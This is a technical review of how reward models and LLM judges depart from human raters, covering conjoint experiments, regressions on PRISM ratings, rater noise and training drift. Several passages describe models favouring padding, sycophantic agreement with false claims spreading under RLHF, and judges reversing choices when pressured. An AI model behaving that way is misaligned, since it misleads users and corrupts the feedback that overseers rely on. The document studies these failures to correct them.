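Conjoint experiments vary many attributes at once, so they can show whether people and models make the same trade-offs between attributes, which testing each one separately can't. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, from September 2026, repeated six published conjoint studies in political science with language models in place of people. The studies covered 13 experimental set-ups, on topics such as immigration, housing and climate agreements. The paper tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each simulated respondent was given a real respondent's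 demographic details and the same profiles to choose between.

These models simulated survey respondents. None was a reward model, and the choices concerned politicians and policies, so the results can't be used to estimate any reward model's effect gap. They are useful here mainly because the researchers checked agreement at several levels of detail.

At the simplest level, the researchers measured how often each feature appeared in the chosen profiles. The simulated shares were close to the human ones in all 13 set-ups for all five models. At the next level, they compared the complete profiles that people and models chose, which depend on how respondents weigh one feature against another. All five models failed this test in three of the six studies. In the other three, at least some models passed, but the test can easily miss differences when there are many possible profiles. At the most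 detailed level, they checked whether each simulated respondent made the same choices as the real person it represented. No model passed this test in any study that allowed it.

The success on single attributes is less impressive than it sounds, because the test is very easy to pass. The researchers measured the distance between real and simulated respondents' shares on a scale from 0 to 1 and accepted anything reliably below 0.3. Suppose half the profiles in an experiment describe women, and real respondents choose a woman 55% of the time. Simulated respondents that chose at random would choose a woman 50% of the time, a distance of only 0.04. If they had the opposite preference and chose a man 55% of the time, the distance would still be 0.07.

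The researchers' other check at this level, a correlation between human and simulated shares, is also lenient. Each option of a two-option feature appears in about half of all chosen profiles, and each option of a ten-option feature in about a tenth, whatever the respondents prefer. This alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose people split 55/45 on a feature with two options and 30/27/23/20 on one with four. If the simulated respondents chose at random, their shares would still have a correlation of 0.94 with the human shares, above the required 0.7.

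The estimated effects are a better guide. A feature that made people more likely to choose a profile usually did the same for the simulated respondents, but the sizes of the simulated effects were much less accurate. The typical error was often more than 5 percentage points, which is the median effect in a set of 15 well-known conjoint studies. In the study of climate agreements, the models got the directions right but the sizes badly wrong. Results also varied between language models by more than sampling error could explain. All these results may overstate the models' accuracy, because the original studies were public and their findings could have been in the models' training data.

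A model can match the direction of people's reactions to each feature but still make the wrong trade-offs because it gets the sizes wrong. If people dislike a policy's cost twice as much as they like its benefit, and a model weighs the two equally, both will react to each feature in the same direction but still choose different policies. A reward model would fail in the same way if it gave the wrong relative weights to lists and factual errors.

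## What ordinary rating data show without an experiment

Bharadwaj and colleagues had only 100 edited pairs for each attribute, whereas public datasets contain tens of thousands of ratings of unedited responses. An analyst can use these datasets to find which attributes go with high ratings, then do the same with a model's scores or choices. But nobody assigned the attributes at random, so these associations may not be causal.

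### Comparing responses to the same prompt

The usual tool is a regression, which gives each attribute a weight. The weight is the expected change in the rating when that attribute increases by a set amount and the other measured attributes stay the same. In its simplest form,

rating = baseline for the conversation + w₁ × length + w₂ × lists + … + error.

Suppose one person asks an easy question and rates a 100-word answer 70 and a 200-word answer 80. Another asks a hard question and rates a 300-word answer 40 and a 400-word answer 50. Across all four answers, longer ones tend to have lower ratings, but within each conversation the longer answer is rated 10 points higher. If each conversation has its own baseline, the regression compares only answers within the same conversation. This removes the influence of everything those answers share, such as the topic, the difficulty of the question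 and the generosity of the rater.

The baseline can't remove differences between the responses. If more accurate models write longer answers, the estimated effect of length will include the effect of accuracy. Adding a term for each language model accounts for differences in average quality between models, but a single model may also write more on questions where it is more accurate.

### What raters rewarded in PRISM

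In October 2026, Chen and colleagues applied this method to PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants, who lived in 35 countries, rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each opening message.

Participants had first rated the importance of seven qualities, including factuality, safety and creativity. The researchers measured each quality from the text. For factuality, for example, they counted numbers and capitalised words. They also measured five features that the survey had not mentioned, including length. For some of these features, the table shows how the rating changed with an increase of one standard deviation, holding the other features, the language model and the display position fixed.

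| Feature | Did the survey ask about a matching quality? | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes | +3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | Yes | +0.05 |

The language model and display position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven text measures raised this to 22.6%. Adding instead the other five features, which nobody had asked about, raised it to 23.1%, so they were at least as informative as the seven. Adding all twelve still left about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

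The result for length seems to contradict Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose raters disliked padding. The two studies used different raters and questions, but both results could be true of the same people. PRISM responses had a median length of 57 words, so longer ones may well have contained more information. The weight on length estimated from ordinary ratings can therefore have the opposite sign to the causal effect of padding.

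In later turns, participants rated two responses from the same model. Longer responses still tended to get higher ratings, but the weight on length was only 1.84. Differences between models may have inflated the weight for opening turns, although later turns also differ from opening ones in other ways.

Chen and colleagues compared each text measure with participants' own descriptions of the responses they had chosen. Caution phrases had almost no relation to perceived safety, so the tiny weight on them doesn't show that people are indifferent to safety. The factuality measure was no more closely related to perceived factuality, but participants did see longer responses as more factual. In the terms of the lens model, length may be a cue from which readers infer that an answer is informative.

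An earlier analysis of PRISM, *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025), found that reasoning and nuance were the strongest predictors of a high rating among the attributes tested. The analysis did not include length. Longer answers have more room for reasoning and nuance, so length may explain part of this result.

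Their results also depended on how they used the ratings. Responses with toxic language got lower scores on average but had higher odds of being the top-rated response in a conversation. The association also reversed for curiosity. Reward model training usually uses only which response won, so a model could learn the opposite of what the full ratings suggest.

### What raters say they want

If stated priorities match behaviour, people who say they care more about creativity should give it more weight in their ratings. Chen and colleagues found almost no sign of this with the text measures. When a participant's priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher, the weight on its text measure was only 0.09 points higher on average (standard error 0.08).

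The researchers then replaced the text measures with perceptions, averaging how creative, factual or safe other participants had found each language model's responses. People who prioritised a quality gave higher ratings to the models that others considered strong on it. The average effect of priorities on the weights was now 0.93 points, and it fell to −0.06 when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality.

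Stated priorities therefore carry information about ratings, though it's unclear why only the perceptions showed this. The perceptions describe a model's responses in general, and averaging them over many people makes them less noisy than a measure of one text. Models with high averages on one quality also tended to have high averages on the others.

Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, but participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities did not detectably predict how much weight they gave length.

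People also differed in how much they rewarded length. The average weight on length was 0.23 on a standardised scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants would prefer shorter answers, but those participants can't be identified from these data. When the researchers estimated each person's weights from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets had an average correlation of only 0.02. Most participants had about six conversations, too few for a reliable personal estimate.

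### Why asking for reasons is not enough

After each conversation, PRISM participants described the response they had first chosen and rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice. The importance they gave to a quality such as factuality was strongly associated with how factual they found the response (0.55 on a standardised scale). Its association was only 0.03 with the matching text measure and 0.05 with response length.

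A person who says they chose an answer because it was informative probably did find it informative. But their stated reason doesn't show whether the answer's facts or its length gave them that impression. If it was the length, they could be reporting their impression honestly without identifying what in the text caused it.

The agreement between reasons and perceptions may also be partly artificial, because participants gave both at the same time, after choosing, and could have made their descriptions fit the choice. Participants in Wu's experiment even justified choices they had never made.

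Asking raters why they chose a response can show which qualities they noticed, but their answers are poor evidence of which features of the text affected them. A developer could ask whether an answer was too long, since comments about length predicted later ratings, but would still have to vary the answer's length to find out whether it caused the choice.

### Fitting the same regression to people and models

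*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) used regression to compare human and model preferences on the same responses. The responses were scientific answers that included citations, drawn from two datasets. SciArena supplied 12,249 comparisons with votes from 102 researchers, and ResearchQA supplied 169 with judgments from annotators with doctoral-level expertise. Three general language models and Skywork-Critic, a generative reward model, judged the same pairs.

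The researchers fitted a separate mixed-effects model to each judge's choices. A mixed-effects model is a regression with overall weights that can also allow for differences between groups, such as subjects or pairs of language models. The predictors included the number of citations and citation diversity, which is higher when the citations are spread evenly over many sources. For example, four citations have a diversity of 2 if each is to a different paper, but 0.81 if three are to one paper and one to another.

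The table shows how many percentage points a response's chance of winning changes when its advantage on a feature grows by one standard deviation. A dash means the result was not statistically significant.

| Feature and dataset | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity, SciArena | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations, SciArena | −3.5 | −2.1 | – | – | −12.8 |
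| Citation diversity, ResearchQA | +11.7 | +7.8 | +8.8 | – | – |
| Length, ResearchQA | +21.4 | +9.1 | +11.2 | +5.9 | – |

People preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations. On SciArena, all four models gave higher scores to answers with more varied citations, but only two clearly gave lower scores to answers with many citations. On ResearchQA, people also penalised answers by 10.1 points when the citations didn't match the reference list, while the models showed no comparable penalty.

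How people and models differed on length depended on the dataset. On SciArena, the three general models preferred longer answers and people did not. On ResearchQA, people preferred longer answers more strongly than any of the models did. An analyst could therefore conclude that models overvalue length or that they undervalue it, depending on which dataset they had. The ResearchQA result is especially hard to interpret because every pair compared answers from the same two language models. If one of them wrote longer and better answers, a preference for quality would look like a preference for length.

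Differences in consistency can also look like differences in preference. Skywork-Critic's two effects on SciArena were both almost four times the human effects, so the ratio between them was nearly the same as the human ratio. The model may weigh variety against number much as people do, but with less random variation in its choices. Llama's ratio was very different, which greater consistency alone can't explain.

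The annotators could also look up the cited papers, while the models saw only the text. To test how the models used that text, Hou and colleagues edited the reference lists in ResearchQA. Scrambling the titles or changing the publication years made the models 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points less likely to choose the edited response. Incorrect past years had a larger effect than impossible future years. The experiment tested only the models, so it doesn't show whether people would have reacted in the same way.

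### Why equal weights can hide a gap

Hou and colleagues stress that their regressions show correlations, not causal effects. They add that an LLM judge can learn to rely on a feature even if it isn't causal.

When two features vary together, a regression may not reveal a mismatch between raters and a reward model, and neither may an accuracy test. Suppose every extra 100 words in a dataset comes with one more useful fact. If raters add 5 points for each fact and a reward model adds 5 points for every 100 words, a regression on length gives both a weight of 5 points per 100 words, so they appear to value length equally. But adding 100 words of padding with no new facts would raise the model's score by 5 points and leave the raters' scores unchanged.

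Adding the number of useful facts to the regression would not help, because facts and length always rise together in these data. A milder version of this problem may explain why the training labels that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined slightly favoured jargon.

Regressions on human ratings still help predict which shortcuts a reward model might learn, because the model trains on data containing the same associations. If ratings are strongly associated with an attribute that people have little reason to value, that attribute is worth testing with edited pairs.

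### Seeing the same qualities but choosing differently

A person and a model may choose different responses because they perceive the responses differently or because they value different qualities. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by asking 21 LLM judges to compare 50,013 response pairs, both overall and on 87 attributes such as warmth, clarity and correctness. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two judges whose answers depended heavily on the order of the responses, as well as individual judgments that changed with the order.

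A smaller study compared the models with seven people on 23 selected pairs. The human majority and the model majority matched on 54 of 55 attribute comparisons, but on only 13 of the 22 overall choices that had a human majority.

In one pair, the user mentioned a plan to see *Batman Begins* the next day. The first response described the film, and the second wished the user a good time. All seven people found the second response warmer, as did all 16 models that gave a consistent answer. Five of the six people who chose an overall winner preferred the warmer response, but the models preferred the first, more factual one by 12 to 9.

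In another pair, the user wanted to tell a business partner that the user's team would write the first draft of a contract. People and models again agreed on which message was warmer. This time the models preferred the warmer message by 15 to 6, while the people preferred the less warm one by 4 to 3. The value of warmth depended on the request, so neither group consistently valued it more.

These cases illustrate the distinction but don't show how often it explains a mismatch. Cao and colleagues selected all but two of the pairs because the models disagreed about them. Many majorities were therefore so narrow that a few changed votes would have reversed them. The people also judged only two or three attributes per pair, many of them easy to see, such as conciseness or humour.

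When two models chose different winners, their judgments of factual accuracy matched only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. Changing how much weight a judge gives to accuracy can't resolve a disagreement about whether an answer is accurate.

How models weigh attributes still appears to matter. Cao and colleagues used regression to estimate the weight each model gave to the 87 attributes. Each model's weights were similar when they repeated the estimate on another part of the data, but the weights differed between models. They then kept each model's attribute judgments and fitted new weights to the reference labels in each dataset. Average agreement with those labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Reweighting can therefore reduce some mismatches without changing a model's attribute judgments, although the new weights may reflect associations as well as real reasons.

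### Looking beyond a fixed list of attributes

Analysts can also use regression to adjust for style. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that its ranking changed after an adjustment for length and markdown formatting. One way to make such an adjustment is to add style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + w × style difference).

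The strengths then estimate how the models would compare if their responses had the same style. But if a model's answers are longer because they are more complete, the adjustment also removes some of their real advantage. In a follow-up, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025) added emoji and positive or negative sentiment to the adjustment, and they warn that a positive tone may go with better answers.

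An analyst may also want to know whether anything matters beyond the attributes already measured. In November 2026, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence*, published a test for this. It works as follows:

1. Use part of the data to learn how length and other recorded characteristics predict the ratings.
2. Predict the remaining ratings and subtract the predictions, which leaves the unexplained part of each rating.
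3. Link texts with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content.
4. Multiply the unexplained parts of each linked pair and add up the products.

If nothing about the text besides its length affects average ratings, the products should average about zero. A large positive total means that similar texts tend to have ratings that differ in the same direction, either too high or too low for their length.

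The test found such a pattern in 3,400 human quality ratings from the OpenAssistant project (p = 0.002). It also found such a pattern in 3,000 response pairs from Chatbot Arena, after adjusting for length and for which language models wrote the responses (p = 0.0008). The Arena preferences came from a small LLM judge, Mistral-7B, rather than from users' votes. Because the two results come from different texts as well as different judges, they can't show whether people and models share the remaining reasons.

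The test also doesn't identify those reasons. Humans rated one reply to each prompt, so the pattern could come from the prompts' topics. The adjustment also left out formatting and tone, which the embeddings may partly capture.

Other researchers try to name the missing attributes. In a common approach described by Hou and colleagues, researchers use a language model, or an analysis of a model's internal features, to generate possible reasons for a set of preferences, then check whether those reasons predict the judgments. Hou and colleagues cite *What's In My Human Feedback?* by Movva and colleagues (2025) as an example that uses internal features. This approach can reveal attributes that nobody thought to list, but an attribute can predict judgments without causing them, so each one still needs to be tested with an edited pair.

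Ordinary data can also help design that experiment, since an average effect depends on the mix of texts tested. If a dataset resembles the prompts on which developers will use the reward model, an experimenter can draw the original responses from it, or weight the results to match its mix, for both the raters and the model.

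## When human judgment is unstable or mistaken

An effect gap shows how far a reward model departs from its raters, but not which of them is right. There are four cases:

| Who responds to the attribute | Should it matter? | Example | Effect gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters and model alike | Yes | Correcting an error that raters notice | About zero |
| Raters and model alike | No | Confident wording on a wrong answer | About zero |
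| Only the model | Usually not | Triple spaces that a web page hides | Large |
| Only the raters | Usually yes | Jargon that makes an answer harder to read | Large |

A model with perfect fidelity reproduces its raters' mistakes along with their good judgment. Suppose confident wording raises the share of raters who choose a wrong answer from 30% to 45%, because fewer of them notice the error. A faithful model will predict the same rise, so the effect gap will be zero. Raters do miss errors in practice. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers marked the fewest factual errors in the text where the researchers found the most. A gap can also be large because the model correctly penalises an error that the raters missed. Whether a gap is a defect therefore depends on what the model ought to match.

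### Ratings without a settled preference

People sometimes rate a response without having any real opinion about it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is common in RLHF data, and that developers should check for it before they combine ratings. They distinguish four kinds of rating:

- **Non-attitudes** have no opinion behind them. One participant in PRISM rated the same AI greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
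- **Constructed preferences** form on the spot and depend on what stands out at the time. Another participant gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which can seem either balanced or evasive.
- **Measurement artefacts** come from confusion or careless reading, such as a score of 47 for a response that merely repeated the prompt.
- **Genuine preferences** tend to stay the same over time and under different wording.

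The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which a participant gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the figures don't measure how often ratings in general lack an underlying preference. Their broader count of 136 inconsistent pairs includes 70 in which the two responses differed, so the difference in scores may have been justified.

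Their other evidence comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 user prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One rater gave 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. However, raters scored the first of these requests 15 points higher than the second on average, so many may have seen a real difference between them.

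Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix suggests a smaller figure. They simulated panels of five raters. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. The reported 18.6% is close to the sum of the two, so removing inconsistent raters seems to have changed about 11% of verdicts. Li and colleagues had also deliberately chosen many borderline prompts, on which a small change in the panel can easily change the majority verdict.

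The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random groups of prompts. But prompts on one theme can range from harmless to dangerous, so a careful rater should score them differently. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. They may have had more settled views, or they may have treated everything on a sensitive theme as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

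### Swapped choices and flipped labels

In Wu's choice-blindness experiment, participants sometimes had to justify a response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Each of the fifty participants faced four of these swaps. They noticed only 18 of the 200, and 39 people noticed none. Of their explanations for the 182 swaps they missed, 42 described something in the substituted text, 69 described something in the response they had really chosen, and 71 were too vague to match to either.

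The swap came after the choice, so an ordinary labelling system would already have recorded it correctly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would choose differently if asked again. The 69 explanations that matched the original choice suggest that many participants still remembered something about it.

Wu studied unstable labels separately, by randomly flipping up to half of the labels in a training set and training two small reward models on it. The average score lead of chosen over rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Part of this drop is only a change of scale. If 75% of raters prefer a response, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a lead of 1.10. Flipping 16% of the labels lowers the share to 67% and the lead to 0.71, but the same response still scores higher.

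With 30% of labels flipped, the smaller model reversed its preference on about 20% of test pairs, although its accuracy fell by only 4.5 percentage points. With half flipped, the labels carried no information, and using the model to pick the best of 64 responses worked no better than picking at random. Yet the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.39 with length. Noisy ratings may thus leave a model relying on length even if the raters don't care about it.

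Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads did more harm, reversing 40% of the smaller model's preferences. People are probably least consistent on such close pairs. But an undecided rater would label about half of them each way, whereas Wu flipped them all, so ordinary indecision should do less damage.

### How much agreement to expect

Repeated ratings show how closely any model could match a set of labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

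A perfect model could still match more than 68% of the labels. Suppose a rater has a settled preference but reports it correctly only with probability q each time. Two reports agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

a = q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

If a is 0.68, q is 0.80. A model that always predicted the rater's settled preference would then match 80% of the labels, and the mismatches would be the rater's errors. For strong preferences, the limit is about 85%. Existing reward models matched only 58.8% of the strong preferences, so noise in the ratings explains little of their failure. These limits are rough because they come from ten people, assume that every pair is equally hard to judge, and ignore that raters could also answer "about the same".

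*TripScore* (2025) makes a similar calculation for travel plans with three possible verdicts, but uses agreement between different people. They agreed 72% of the time, which implies a limit of 84%. This version assumes that each plan has one correct verdict, so it would count real differences in taste as noise. Asking the same person twice avoids this. If people agree with themselves 68% of the time but with each other only 55% of the time, stable differences between them account for the 13-point gap.

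Noise also shrinks attribute effects. If raters report the wrong choice 20% of the time, an attribute that truly raises the share choosing a response by 10 points will appear to raise it by (1 − 2 × 0.2) × 10 = 6 points. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight well-known conjoint studies and found that much of the variation in answers was effectively random. Their correction requires only one repeated question per respondent.

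A reward model trained or calibrated on noisy choices learns to predict noisy choices, so its effects shrink too. Correcting only the raters' effect for noise would therefore create an effect gap of 4 points in this example, even for a perfectly faithful model.

### When raters want different things

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noisy disagreement from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience. Noisy disagreement comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and better methods can reduce it.

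Suppose half the raters choose the version with a list 70% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time. The average effect is zero, so a reward model whose scores don't depend on lists has no effect gap. But its prediction of 50% is wrong by 20 percentage points for every rater. A model whose only input is the text can't do better, because it has to make the same prediction for every rater.

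*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that an average marginal component effect (AMCE) can even indicate the opposite of what most people prefer. For example, if 60% of raters choose the list 55% of the time and the other 40% choose it 30% of the time, the overall share is 45%. A model trained on the pooled choices would learn to penalise lists, although most raters like them. *PEBS* (2026) points out that pooling fits an average rater who may not match any real rater.

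The experimenter should therefore estimate the effect gap separately for each group, but the groups may be hard to find. In Li and colleagues' data, features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in harm ratings, while traits such as education and political views explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis allowed the traits to interact. Some traits changed the weight people gave to particular harms, but only slightly.

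Repeated judgments from each person may reveal more. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to identify which of four annotators had produced a label and its written explanation. It was right 57% of the time when given one annotation and 96% when given the average of fifty from the same person. The classifier could have recognised writing style as well as judgment, which weakens the result as evidence of stable preferences.

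### Crowds, experts, language models and stated rules

If a reward model is meant to serve ordinary users, the majority judgment of a crowd is the natural standard. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, and no researcher has to decide what people ought to like. But mistakes that most raters share do not cancel out, and a majority vote hides minority views. The result also depends on who is in the crowd, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends choosing raters who reflect the diversity of the target population.

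In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Participants accepted more errors when they had to correct each figure they flagged as wrong. Raters who must explain every error they report may likewise report fewer. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, so paying raters to be careful may not be enough.

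Experts with time to check are the better standard for facts, as the comparison between Hosking and colleagues and their crowdworkers suggests. But they cost more and may want different things from an answer than its users do, such as more technical detail. Expertise is also less useful for settling questions of taste. *TASTE* (2026) collected votes from five designers on pairs of AI-generated graphics, and on average 74% of the panel sided with its majority, compared with the 69% expected if all five had voted at random.

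An LLM judge is cheap and can be as reliable as a person. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an LLM judge scored 168 images against a written explanation. The judge's scores correlated at 0.70 with the people's average, while each person's correlated at 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three. But a judge can repeat the same bias every time, so consistency isn't evidence of accuracy, as *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) notes about its own LLM annotator. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an LLM judge matched only 59.6% of users' strong preferences on the personal questions and chose personalised answers much more often than the users did.

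LLM judges can also be easy to sway. Wu told thirteen of them that the response they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model reversed its choice in 91% of trials.

A stated rule can rank answers without collecting human judgments. Fein and colleagues rank an unhedged correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer. The rule is easy to apply when the correct answers are known, and widely held mistakes don't change it. But it doesn't show how much better one answer is than another, and it doesn't cover warmth or jargon, for example. It also assumes that the judge can tell which answers are correct.

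A rater who can't tell whether an answer is correct may reasonably prefer one without hedges. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models' hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and their unhedged answers 40% of the time, so a hedge was a weak but real sign of error. Raters who also penalise a hedge that an experimenter has added to an unchanged claim are misapplying this habit, because the added hedge doesn't make the claim any more likely to be wrong.

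### As people judge, or as they would if informed

One view is that a reward model should represent people's judgments as they are, because its purpose is to predict preferences. People have some authority over what they like, and a developer who corrects their choices may replace their values with the developer's own. Personalised answers are an example. When the AI had ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer that used what it knew about them in 38.7% of comparisons and the other answer in 41.9%. An outsider might have expected personalisation to improve the answers, but the participants were judging the use of their own information, so there is little reason to overrule them.

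On the opposing view, a reward model should represent what people would choose if they knew the relevant facts. Someone who picks a persuasive but false answer usually wants a true one, and would change their mind if they learned of the error. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to say what comforts patients at the time instead of what helps them later. This could happen even if the reward model predicted the patients' ratings perfectly.

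This second standard is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide which facts are relevant and how to present them. Some people may have no settled preference to discover, and questioning them can create one. Wu cites an earlier experiment in which secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote.

The first view is more convincing for matters of taste and the second for factual errors, and an experiment can help distinguish the two. One group of raters chooses between edited responses. Another group chooses between the same responses after reading a neutral note that identifies any false statements. Suppose confident wording on a wrong answer raises the log-odds of preferring it by 0.6 for the first group, 0.1 for the second and 0.6 for the reward model. The effect gap is then zero relative to the first group and 0.5 relative to the second. If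 raters dislike jargon just as much after learning that both versions are accurate, their dislike is probably a matter of taste, and the reward model's scores should reflect it.

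## Which mismatches do most damage in training

The damage a mismatch does in training depends on the size of the effect gap, how often the attribute appears in the language model's responses before training, and how hard the developer trains. Training makes high-scoring responses more common among those the model already writes, so a small gap can change the model more than a large one. Even after a developer has decided whose judgments the reward model should match, the largest gap may not be the best one to correct first.

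### From an effect gap to a change in behaviour

Let p0(y) be the chance that the starting model writes response y to a prompt, r(y) the response's score, and b the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. The ideal trade-off between score and penalty is

p*(y) ∝ p0(y) × exp(r(y)/b),

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. If one response scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its relative likelihood by e^(1/b). That factor is 1.6 when b is 2 and 148 when b is 0.2, so a large b means light training and a small b means heavy training.

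Now let a(y) be an attribute of the response, such as its word count, or 1 if it contains a list and 0 if it doesn't. The attribute's average after training is

E*[a] = E0[a × exp(r/b)] / E0[exp(r/b)],

where E0 is an average over the starting model's responses. When b is large, exp(r/b) is close to 1 + r/b. Substituting this and dropping the smaller terms leaves

E*[a] − E0[a] ≈ Cov(a, r)/b.

The covariance is positive if responses with more of the attribute tend to score higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this result and an exact version for any b.

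Some of this drift is what raters want. To find the excess, imagine training the same starting model on a reward r_human that captures the raters' preferences exactly, on the same scale and with the same b. Subtracting one drift from the other gives

excess drift ≈ Cov(a, r_model − r_human)/b.

The difference r_model − r_human is how much the reward model overrates a response. The covariance measures whether overrated responses tend to have the attribute, and dividing by b accounts for the strength of training.

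For an attribute that is either present or absent, the covariance equals p(1 − p) × D, where p is the share of the starting model's responses that have the attribute and D is how much more, on average, the reward model overrates those responses than the others. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half the responses have the attribute but only about 0.01 when 1% do, in which case training has few such responses to favour. If attributes vary independently and their effects add up, D is the effect gap.

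### A rare attribute and a common one

Suppose raters care about neither of two independent attributes, A and B. The reward model adds 2 points for A and 0.3 points for B. The exact formula multiplies each attribute's odds by exp(gap/b):

| Attribute | Effect gap | Share before training | Share after light training (b = 2) | Share after heavy training (b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
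| B | 0.3 | 50% | 53.7% | 81.8% |

Under light training, B gains 3.7 percentage points and A gains 1.7, although A's gap is nearly seven times as large. Under heavy training, A spreads to almost every response. The two gains are equal when b is about 0.84. As training gets heavier, what matters most therefore shifts from how common an attribute is to how large its gap is.

The covariance approximation predicts a gain of 3.75 points for B at b = 2, which is almost exact, but only 1.0 for A. It is accurate only when the gap is much smaller than b.

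When a reward model instead wrongly penalises an attribute, the drop in percentage points can understate the damage, because a share of 5% can't fall by more than 5 points. Suppose 5% of responses contain a hedge and the gap is −2. At b = 2 the share falls to 1.9%, a drop of only 3 points, but about three fifths of the hedges have disappeared. If the hedges marked doubtful answers, users have lost most of those warnings.

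The faults that training adds differ in how much harm they do and how easily people notice them. Suppose light training adds about 17 invented details and 37 unnecessary lists per 1,000 responses. If readers miss half of the invented details and each missed one wastes 30 minutes, they lose about four hours in total. If each list wastes five seconds, they lose about three minutes. Testers are also more likely to catch obvious faults before release.

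### When the effect gap gives the wrong forecast

Attributes rarely vary independently. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points too many for every extra 100 words but gives lists the same weight as raters do. If the starting model's answers with lists are 100 words longer on average, D is 0.5 for lists even though their effect gap is zero. Training will then produce more lists as well as longer answers.

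A perfect experiment on edited pairs would find no mismatch for lists, so it would not predict this drift. The simple comparison of responses with and without lists would predict it if the responses came from the starting model, because training acts on the same confounded responses. That confounding makes the comparison a poor guide to causes, so the developer still needs the edited pairs to learn that the problem to correct is length.

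Average scores can also mislead when training is heavy. Suppose half of a starting model's answers agree with a user's false claim and half correct it. The corrections all score 1. Of the agreeing answers, 95% score 0 and 5% are so well written that they score 5, so the agreeing answers average 0.25. With lighter training (b = 5), agreement falls from 50% to 47%. With heavier training (b = 1), which concentrates on the few high-scoring answers, agreement rises from 50% to 75%. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen.

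A reward model may not reward agreement even when raters choose it most of the time. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs and 1% of the time in the tenth. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score corrections slightly higher on average. A forecast of drift should therefore measure human preferences in log-odds, as the training formula does.

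### Length

The clearest early case of a reward model's bias changing a language model is the bias toward longer responses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets. On one set of general questions, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers compared scores before and after training among responses of similar length, only 2% of the total gain in reward remained for the general questions, 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions.

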